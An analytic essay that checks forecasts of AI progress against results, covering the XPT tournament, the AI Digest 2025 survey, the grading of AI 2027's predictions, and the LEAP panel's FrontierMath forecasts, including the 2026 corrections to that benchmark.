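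"Probability assigned to the achieved outcome" only makes sense as the chance of a result at least as high as the one that occurred, because a forecaster who thinks a score could be anything from 60% to 95% gives almost no probability to any exact value. For the Olympiad, where participants forecast a year, the equivalent is the chance of a gold medal in 2025 or earlier. Subtracting a figure from 100% gives the result's position in the forecast distribution, so the MATH score was at about the 91st percentile for superforecasters and the 79th for domain experts.

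All eight figures are below 50%, so by the definition used here the results beat both groups' forecasts every time, but by very different margins. The QuALITY result was only slightly above the middle of the experts' distribution. The results on all three tests were inside both groups' central 90% intervals, whereas both language-model results in the first round of the Hypermind contest were above the interval. The Olympiad result was outside the superforecasters' 90% interval but inside the experts'.

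A calibrated forecaster would get figures like these spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with an average near 50%. How unlucky would such a forecaster have to be to average as little as these groups did? If the four questions were independent and the average is a (written as a fraction, and no more than 0.25), the chance of an average that low or lower is

(4a)⁴ / 24.

That chance would be about 0.1% for the superforecasters' average and 4% for the experts' if the questions were independent, but they were not, since better language models help with all four. At the other extreme, if all four figures always came out equal, the chances would be 9.7% and 24.6%. The true chances are somewhere between, so the superforecasters' record is fairly strong evidence that they expected too little from AI, while the experts' could well be bad luck. The resolved questions also included other indicators of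 AI progress, and if the institute's summary features the most surprising ones, both groups look worse than they should.

The figures are not suitable as scores, because a forecaster certain of 100% on every test would have received the maximum each time. The experts' higher figures count in their favour here mainly because both groups' medians were too low. In 2023, Steinhardt examined the MATH and MMLU forecasts and noted that the AI experts had given narrower ranges than the superforecasters, so the experts did not get higher figures simply by giving wider ranges.

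The experts' figure also depends heavily on which score is used. Steinhardt put the AI experts' median for MATH in 2024 at about 80% and their 95th percentile at 95%. The best score by the end of that year was 94.8%, almost exactly at the 95th percentile, so using it would have made the experts' figure about 5% instead of 21.4%. The question was probably resolved with an earlier or lower score, although a different way of combining the individual forecasts would also change the figure.

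### What the superforecasters knew about MATH

In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%. The typical first-stage forecast was made in July, when Minerva's score of 50.3% was already public. Many superforecasters therefore gave a 5% chance that the record would rise by more than 4.7 points in two years. They most likely did not know that the record had moved. Steinhardt thought some might have run out of time, and that the AI experts, whose first forecasts were much higher, might have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva.

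By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts substantially. At least one participant had read about the Hypermind misses and told the others to take them as a warning. Even so, in August 2023 the Metaculus crowd, with almost a year's more information, gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH result would exceed the 95th percentile of the superforecasters' final forecasts, and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. According to the institute's figures, neither result did, though MMLU came close.

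Knowing the current record gives domain experts an advantage that has little to do with judgement. A generalist who starts from an out-of-date record will forecast too low even with sensible views about how fast scores rise. Question writers can fix this fairly easily by putting the current record and its date next to the question, although a Hypermind participant suspected that this practice had pulled forecasts down.

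It is unclear how much the months of discussion improved the benchmark forecasts. Karger said there was not enough data to compare early and late forecasts on the short-range questions, and called this a flaw of the project. The 45 short-range questions were spread over several fields, and too few people answered the same one at both the start and the end of the tournament. Superforecasters did revise their forecasts on MATH, but they may have learned about Minerva from teammates, the news or their own reading.

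### Accuracy on all 38 questions

Experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions, but over all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations in accuracy scores between the most and least accurate groups of participants, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. The gap was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

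The climate questions help to explain how experts could be less surprised by AI and still only draw level overall:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

Both groups expected far too much progress in carbon capture. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. A general belief that technology changes slowly therefore does not explain why participants underestimated AI progress.

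Superforecasters predicted less change than the domain experts on both climate questions and all four AI outcomes. They were therefore less accurate than the experts when progress was fast and more accurate when it was slow. Experts may tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, and in AI the more optimistic forecasts happened to be closer to the truth. Six outcomes are too few to establish this tendency, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the experts' greater accuracy on AI as proof of better understanding.

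One laboratory can set a benchmark record with a single published result, but to lower the price of hydrogen or capture more carbon, companies have to finance and build plants, which can take years even when the technology works. Forecasters might reasonably be more cautious than these participants were about quantities that depend on building plants, and less cautious about benchmark scores.

### Two simple rules

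The institute also compared participants' forecasts with two rules that require no judgement, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule.

Much of this result comes from the mix of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, and others were about quantities that change slowly. Suppose there are twenty independent events, each with a true chance of 3%. A forecaster who gives 3% for each is exactly right. But there is a 54% chance that none of the twenty happens, in which case a no-change rule, which assigns 0% to each, gets a perfect Brier score and beats the forecaster. Over a few quiet years, a no-change rule will often score better than people who have judged the risks correctly.

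The same rule would have done badly on MATH, because it would have predicted that the record would stay at 50.3%. The participants' final forecasts were much higher and still too low. A trend rule is a more serious competitor on benchmarks because it predicts rising scores. But its good result in the XPT is an average over all resolved questions, including those on weapons and energy, so by itself it is weak evidence of how well extrapolating past benchmark scores would have worked.

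The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, enough to move a forecaster from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. The median may also have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence for this was weak, and it did not beat the trend rule. Taking the median probably helped less on the AI questions, where most people in both groups seem to have erred in the same direction.

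### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The groups disagreed most on the long-run forecasts. AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period, the experts gave 12% and the superforecasters 2%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument barely changed either group's views. Some participants later said that they had lost energy by the time the teams merged.

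To see whether short-run accuracy could help settle this disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared each quarter's median risk estimates. It also calculated the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about several long-run risks. All were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate.

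The test could easily have missed a modest relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 in size to be distinguishable from chance. Each participant's accuracy score was a noisy measure of skill, because it depended on a limited number of questions and on which ones they answered, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Most of the 38 questions were also not about AI benchmarks. If people who forecast AI well did have distinctive views on AI risk, an accuracy score that included questions on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons would partly hide it.

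Better data would not remove a more basic difficulty. Short-run results can separate two camps only if the camps made different short-run forecasts, and to a large extent they did not. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most concerned about AI risk made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. Someone who thinks AI will probably stay under control and someone who expects disaster can agree about next year's MATH score, in which case the score is not evidence for either view.

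The institute later looked for better short-run questions. It brought together 22 people, in one group that put the risk from AI by 2100 at around 25% and a sceptical group that put it at around 0.1%. Participants said how their estimates would change if various events happened by 2030. According to Karger's account in Rodriguez and Harris, the answer to the best of these questions could be expected to narrow the gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one point. The two groups gave nearly the same chance, 88% and 90%, that AI would outperform humans in almost all economically important work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and when.

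Forecasters who gave higher probabilities to the results on MATH and the Olympiad deserve only slightly more trust about extinction. A forecast of extinction also depends on judgements about whether developers can control very capable systems, how governments will respond and how resilient societies are, and benchmark scores don't test those judgements. For the same reason, the superforecasters' low forecasts for MMLU don't refute their low estimates of AI risk. But anyone who accepted those estimates mainly because of the superforecasters' reputation for accuracy now has less reason to accept them.

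Forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks should be a better guide to their other forecasts when the questions are similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to learn which kinds of forecaster deserve more weight at longer range. The XPT doesn't support that idea for long-range questions about catastrophe, but it is more plausible for questions about how soon AI will acquire some ability. XPT participants forecast when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a human), answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. If the superforecasters underestimated progress on three language tests and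 the Olympiad for reasons that also affect this forecast, 2060 is probably too late. The same argument applies less strongly to the experts' date, because the results surprised them less.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and AI experts at 9%. The institute plans to use the results to check whether people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight. Any argument from benchmark forecasts to the more distant future has to assume that they are.

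## Two forecasts of 2025: the AI Digest survey and AI 2027

Forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 came much closer to the results than Hypermind's forecasts for 2022, and on one well-known programming test they were too high. The best evidence comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran at the end of 2024, and from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of possible AI development through 2027 that a research group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The two are not independent, because Eli Lifland, who had forecast MATH and MMLU scores in 2021, helped run the survey and co-wrote the scenario.

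### Who answered the survey

AI Digest collected answers to its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that 421 people took part and every question was optional. Five of the eleven questions were about benchmarks that test skills useful for AI research. The others covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI.

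The organisers found respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and their own contacts. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) adds that some notable AI researchers shared their forecasts, so some of their followers may have joined in. Epoch AI, which wrote up the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

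A few respondents had strong forecasting credentials. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. But most were people who followed AI closely and thought it was moving fast, rather than professional forecasters or senior experts. That made them especially likely to forecast too high.

In late December, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model with record scores on two of the five benchmarks. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The published forecasts combine the two groups.

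### The five benchmarks

The group forecast for each benchmark is the median of the respondents' medians. The last column is the actual gain divided by the gain the group forecast implied, so 1 means a perfect forecast.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
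| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

Four of the five results beat the forecast, two of them only barely. On Hypermind's 2022 question about MATH, the same ratio was 7.5. The AI Digest respondents expected very large gains within a year, and these mostly occurred.

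About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of those intervals contained the result, almost exactly as expected from calibrated forecasters. Coverage ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. This is weaker evidence of calibration than the number of intervals suggests, because all 684 covered only five outcomes. If one score had been ten points higher, dozens of intervals that contained it could have missed it.

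Some of the results are less exact than they look in the table. RE-Bench has seven open-ended research problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching a human expert's reference solution. The question covered all seven problems, but the 1.13 comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which were not tested, might have scored higher. Some respondents predicted scores above 1.82, roughly the highest score possible, apparently without considering that there was a limit.

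OSWorld's developers keep changing the test. An update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and about a tenth of them depend on live websites, so the 24.5% and 72.6% scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch also raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after first publishing its analysis. Respondents who gave low forecasts had argued that language models were bad at reading screens. Epoch replies that software can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen, which few people knew at the time.

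### Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which teams look for weaknesses in computer programs. The median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch read explanations written by a few dozen respondents and suggests two reasons for the error. Many people said the test was hard without looking at how fast scores had been rising. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but the companies did publish them.

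The organisers contributed to the error by giving respondents a starting score that was too low. They said the record was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, as Binksmith and colleagues acknowledged in May 2025. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% gives a forecast of 72%, which would have halved the error.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems reported by users of open-source Python software. A model must edit the code to pass tests it cannot see. Respondents expected the best score at the end of 2025 to be 88%. They argued that reasoning models suited this kind of task, that companies were working hard to raise this score, and that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores begin to climb. The actual best score was 80.9%. Epoch agrees with all three arguments and finds it slightly puzzling that the score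 did not get closer to 90%.

Faulty questions do not seem to explain the shortfall, because other analyses put the share of bad items at only 5–10%. But Epoch found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run on the test. The median respondent therefore expected a single model to solve slightly more of the test than all of these models combined.

The starting score was a problem here too, but in the other direction. Respondents who answered after o3's announcement could start from its reported 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because o3 had five attempts at each problem and their rules allowed only one. The best score under those rules at the end of December was 62%. A forecast of 88% implies a gain of about 16 points from 71.7%. Adding 16 points to 62% gives 78%, which is much closer to the result. This is a rough check, since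 many people answered before o3's announcement and started from 55%. Still, on both of these benchmarks, forecasters seem to have predicted the year's gain better than the final score.

### FrontierMath before and after o3

The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was only 0.7 points from the result, but it combined early forecasts that were mostly too low with later ones that were mostly too high. When the survey opened, the best score was 2%. The median of the forecasts made before o3 was about 30 points too low, which puts it at around 11% for the end of 2025. OpenAI then announced that o3 had scored about 24%, so the best score had passed that median before 2025 began. People who answered later overreacted somewhat, and their median was about 10 points too high.

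If AI Digest had closed the survey a week before Christmas, the FrontierMath forecast would have been its least accurate and would probably have become another well-known example of forecasters underestimating AI. A different mix of early and late respondents would also have moved the median by several points. The forecast's accuracy is therefore not good evidence that anyone understood how fast FrontierMath scores would rise.

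The 24% was OpenAI's measurement, and AI Digest marked it as unconfirmed because nobody outside the company knew how much the run had cost. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark from Epoch and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from 50 held back for testing. In Epoch's later tests, o3's highest score was about 18.7%. The 40.7% at the end of 2025 was also Epoch's measurement. Using Epoch's measurements for both scores, the record rose by 22 points over the year, rather than the 17 points calculated from OpenAI's figure.

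Epoch's writer did worse than the median respondent. In May 2025 the writer expected a score clearly above 50% by December, and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so one might expect a model that could solve most graduate-level problems to score close to 75%. But these levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems a model could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without a full proof. The writer also admits reading too much into o3's sudden jump.

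### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they were not more accurate. Leaderboard scores ranged from about −6 to 2, with higher scores being better. On the benchmark questions, the short-timeline group averaged −0.014 and the long-timeline group averaged 0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

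That test allows only for chance in who answered the survey. Everyone forecast the same five scores, so the ranking of the two groups also depends on how those few scores turned out. A score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified would have favored the highest forecasts and might have put the short-timeline group ahead.

Respondents were about right on benchmarks, and those who expected human-level AI after 2030, the median date, did just as well as the rest. The AI Futures Project remarks that the results would "naively" suggest that 2030 is on track, but they support the later dates equally. As in the XPT, forecasters can also agree about the short run and disagree about the long run. Epoch gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away. They differ largely over how much we can infer about real work from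 benchmark scores.

The three AI Futures Project staff who published their rankings did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, 41st. Kokotajlo answered before o3, and ranked 8th among the 138 people who did so. All three did better than most on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because they forecast too high. Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, kept his own ranking private.

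### Revenue

The survey's largest miss was on revenue rather than a benchmark. AI Digest asked forecasters to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, meaning their latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% intervals contained that figure.

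Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for the year instead of annualised revenue, which would be higher because revenue was growing. Cotra misread the question this way, and wrote on Planned Obsolescence that total revenue in 2025 came very close to the $17 billion she had predicted. But she concluded that the misreading made little difference, because she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was annualised, by a growth rate. Of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and two clearly meant the year's total.

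The starting figure was also out of date. AI Digest gave $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, so the old figure explains perhaps 40% of the gap. The rest is because forecasters underestimated growth, as actual revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a year.

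Cotra's forecasts were slightly too high on most of the benchmarks and far too low on revenue. She notes that the usual complaint is the reverse, that people underrate progress on tests and overrate how useful AI will be. Epoch draws a similar lesson. Its respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term AI than almost anyone, yet they expected only half the actual revenue. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness because it depends on prices and on how much computing power AI companies set aside for customers, but nobody can raise it by tuning a model to a test.

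On the remaining questions, respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high". Epoch counts this as having happened, although in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced the rating system used in the question.

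### How AI 2027 turns dates into a pace

AI 2027 tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, and gives dated figures for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and other quantities. In the story, AI takes over all the company's programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, by the end of that year.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They expressed each comparison as a multiplier, where 1 means that progress kept pace with the scenario, 2 that it was twice as fast and 0.5 that it was half as fast. For a level that both the scenario and reality have reached,

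pace = time taken in the scenario ÷ time taken in reality.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months. Its valuation therefore grew at 33% to 50% of the scenario's pace (2/6 to 3/6), depending on the exact days used. Lifland later gave the graded figure as 44% in a reply to a post on the blog Second Thoughts.

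A multiplier can also move the scenario's later dates. The start of 2027 is 21 months after April 2025, and at 65% of the predicted pace those 21 months become 32, which moves the date to December 2027. The end of 2027 goes from 33 months after April 2025 to 51, or mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo reach the same range, late 2027 to mid-2029, for the period between fully automated programming and superintelligence. They then move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before. The calculation assumes that the scenario gets the events and their order right and only the speed wrong, which nine months of data can't establish.

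### The grades for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that quantitative progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. They judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but be unreliable in use. One exception was the leading company's lead over its competitors, which the scenario put at three to nine months but was actually two months at most.

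The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was again too high. AI 2027 predicted that the record would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score in time to count was 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The record rose by 2.5 points instead of 13, which is 19% of the predicted pace if the predicted score rises in a straight line. At the end of the year the record was still about four points short of 85%.

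But the starting point of 72% is close to o3's score from several attempts, while Opus 4.1's 74.5% was for a single attempt. If the single-attempt record in April was nearer 65%, the gain was 9.5 points out of a predicted 20, or 48% of the predicted pace. Anthropic had also reported 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 when the model could make several attempts and choose among them. All of these scores are below the predicted 85%, so the prediction was too high, but the size of the error depends on whether several attempts were allowed, which the scenario did not specify.

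The grade for programming time horizons depends even more on the choice of comparison. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, here 80%. One of the forecasting models in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, published with the scenario, extended the trend in time horizons to predict when AI would do any programming task better, faster and more cheaply than a leading company's best engineers. Progress in 2025 was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of that forecasting model in which this happens in March 2027. But the graph that the AI Futures Project originally shared contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve predicted.

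Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 1.04 shows that the model described the trend well, while the 0.66 is the fair grade for what the graph led readers to expect. Lifland and Kokotajlo report both, and add that their newer model would have given a figure in between.

Their lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. It was low mainly because they had changed their minds about the starting level. When they wrote the scenario, they thought AI was already speeding up this work noticeably. The research group METR then ran a controlled experiment in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year came out close to their old estimate for the beginning. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that the slope of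 the line was about what they had expected but the whole line was lower. A pace multiplier doesn't show this difference, because overestimating the starting level lowers it just as slow progress does.

AI 2027 predicted that OpenAI would have revenue of $18 billion a year, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. This forecast was much closer than the median AI Digest respondent's, though it was written a few months later and covered only one company.

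### What the 65% depends on

The overall figure depends on how the grades are combined. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead grouped the predictions into categories first, so that computing power counted once, which gives between 58% and 66%. They reasoned that people disagree about how capable AI will be for a given amount of computing power. This is sensible, but a reader who sees only "65%" would not know that another reasonable method gives 84%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside reader's assessment about six months after the scenario's publication, put progress about one month behind it, or roughly 83% of its pace.

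A pace below 100% can also make the forecasters' error look larger than it was. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was later still. They thought the scenario was plausible and possibly the single most likely course of events, but that things would more likely than not go slower. The scenario also gave no intervals around its 2025 figures, so readers can't tell whether 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified was at the 40th percentile of their expectations or the 5th.

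The estimate has since risen. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that progress was running at about 75% of the predicted pace, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged. Some of the increase reflects real events, since the valuation of the leading companies had caught up with the scenario and revenue had moved further ahead of it. But the August grading also left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified. Removing that prediction, one of the worst misses, raises the average even if nothing in the world has changed, although it is reasonable to stop grading predictions whose dates are long past. The largest remaining error was about public concern, which grew more slowly than forecast in the scenario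 and by the survey's respondents.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again in January 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up programming. The new survey closed on 25 January, and its questions resolve at the end of December.

Cotra published her own forecasts for 2026 that month, and some soon proved too low. The longest time horizon then measured at a 50% success rate was just under five hours, and she predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the doubling rate from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March she considered even this higher forecast clearly too conservative.

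She had also named ten tasks and estimated the chance that AI could do each by December, at about 80% for five of them and about 20% for five harder ones. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked them in mid-August and judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI was furthest ahead in mathematics, where several systems had earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but organising a wedding for 100 guests was still well out of reach. She cautioned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. In January, people whose judgement she respected had told her that the forecasts were probably somewhat too optimistic.

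Her forecast for a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was holding up better than her time-horizon forecast, which failed within two months. The index combines scores from 37 benchmarks, and she expected the top score to rise from 154 to 169 over the year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the level at 161 in August, with growth of 15 points a year. At that rate it would end 2026 at about 167, slightly below her forecast.

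## The LEAP panel on mathematics: FrontierMath and open problems

AI Digest's respondents forecast the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, partly by luck. About six months later, in summer 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. In its next survey, the panel forecast when AI would help solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI did so about a year later. Mathematics is therefore one of the few fields where we can check whether unexpectedly fast progress on a test coincided with unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics itself.

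### The panel

A total of 339 experts completed at least one of LEAP's first three surveys: 119 from policy organisations, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also take part. Each survey has five or six questions, and panellists explain their forecasts in writing. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. The organisers plan to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions to see who changes their mind.

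LEAP avoids two of the XPT's weaknesses. Its panellists all get the same questions, so hundreds of experts forecast each benchmark instead of a handful. The organisers also show the current record next to the question, so panellists don't need to know it beforehand. For FrontierMath, the record shown was 19%, which Epoch had measured for OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025.

The experts are a small, self-selected group. The organisers had about 4,000 people on their lists, and 280 took part. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, while staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences and found their main results hardly changed. The shortage of laboratory staff could still matter for benchmark questions, because they are the most likely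 to know about unreleased models.

On questions where LEAP asked for a range, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation in their forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%. A single expert's range would therefore leave out about half of the variation. Little of the disagreement was between professions, as computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts on most questions.

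### Forecasts for FrontierMath

The question covered FrontierMath's three original tiers of difficulty.

| Date | Public's median | Experts' median | Typical expert's 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 27% | 31% | 23% to 41% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 38% to 70% |
| End of 2030 | 50% | 75% | 52% to 93% |

The last column shows the median of the experts' 25th percentiles and the median of their 75th percentiles. Superforecasters' forecasts were similar to the experts'. For 2030, about 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more, the level at which LEAP counts the test as saturated.

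The record had already risen to 29% by August 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts it at 40.7% at the end of the year. The experts had expected a gain of 12 points from the starting score of 19%. The actual gain was 1.8 times what they had expected and 2.7 times what the public had expected.

The result was just below the typical expert's 75th percentile, so it was high but not unusual by that expert's own forecast. But at least three-quarters of the experts had medians below it, because the experts gave fairly wide ranges and mostly forecast too low. The public's ranges were lower and narrower, and the result was above their typical 75th percentile of 35%.

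Panellists with high forecasts often argued from earlier benchmarks. One pointed out that the best score on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023, and thought FrontierMath could reach 70% to 80% by 2028 if it followed the same pattern. Others noted that reasoning models were new and likely to improve quickly, and that mathematics suits them because a computer can check the answers. Those with low forecasts thought the fastest progress was over, or that developers would run out of good human-written mathematics to train on. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics.

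Todd (2026), a member of the panel, later reviewed his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He reports that he predicted 32% for the first date and 97% for 2030. He gives the first date as the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about 1 January 2026, so his forecast was probably about 9 points too low rather than about 60. Todd thinks he went wrong mainly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether this would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it was a doubling and more doublings could follow.

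### The June 2026 revision

By September 2026 the best score on FrontierMath was 94%, according to Todd. Epoch had changed the test since the 40.7% score, so the 94% does not resolve LEAP's question. If it did, it would have exceeded the experts' median forecast for 2030 by 19 points, more than four years early.

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were right, and released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems, a figure that includes the harder Tier 4, which LEAP's question left out. Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, Epoch corrected 123 and removed five, a total of 43%.

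Errors on this scale can limit the highest possible score, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer on file is wrong. If a third of the problems were impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67% on the original version. If every problem that Epoch corrected or removed was impossible to get right, the highest possible score was 57%.

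Earlier tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 fit this picture. Epoch gave the model up to 32 attempts at each problem. The share it solved at least once rose from 29% with one attempt to only 46% with 32, and each doubling of attempts added less than the one before. Across all of Epoch's tests, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Flaws in the test probably explain part of this limit, which Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* attributes to the models. The 57% matches the share of problems in which Epoch later found no errors, though the two sets of problems may differ.

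The 94% almost certainly comes from the corrected version, since a model could hardly have scored so high on the original. Subtracting 40.7% from 94% therefore doesn't show how much AI improved in nine months. Dividing 40.7% by the two possible ceilings gives 61% and 71%, a rough guide to what the best model of December 2025 might have scored on the corrected problems. A rise from there to 94% is still fast, but much smaller than the 53-point difference between the published scores.

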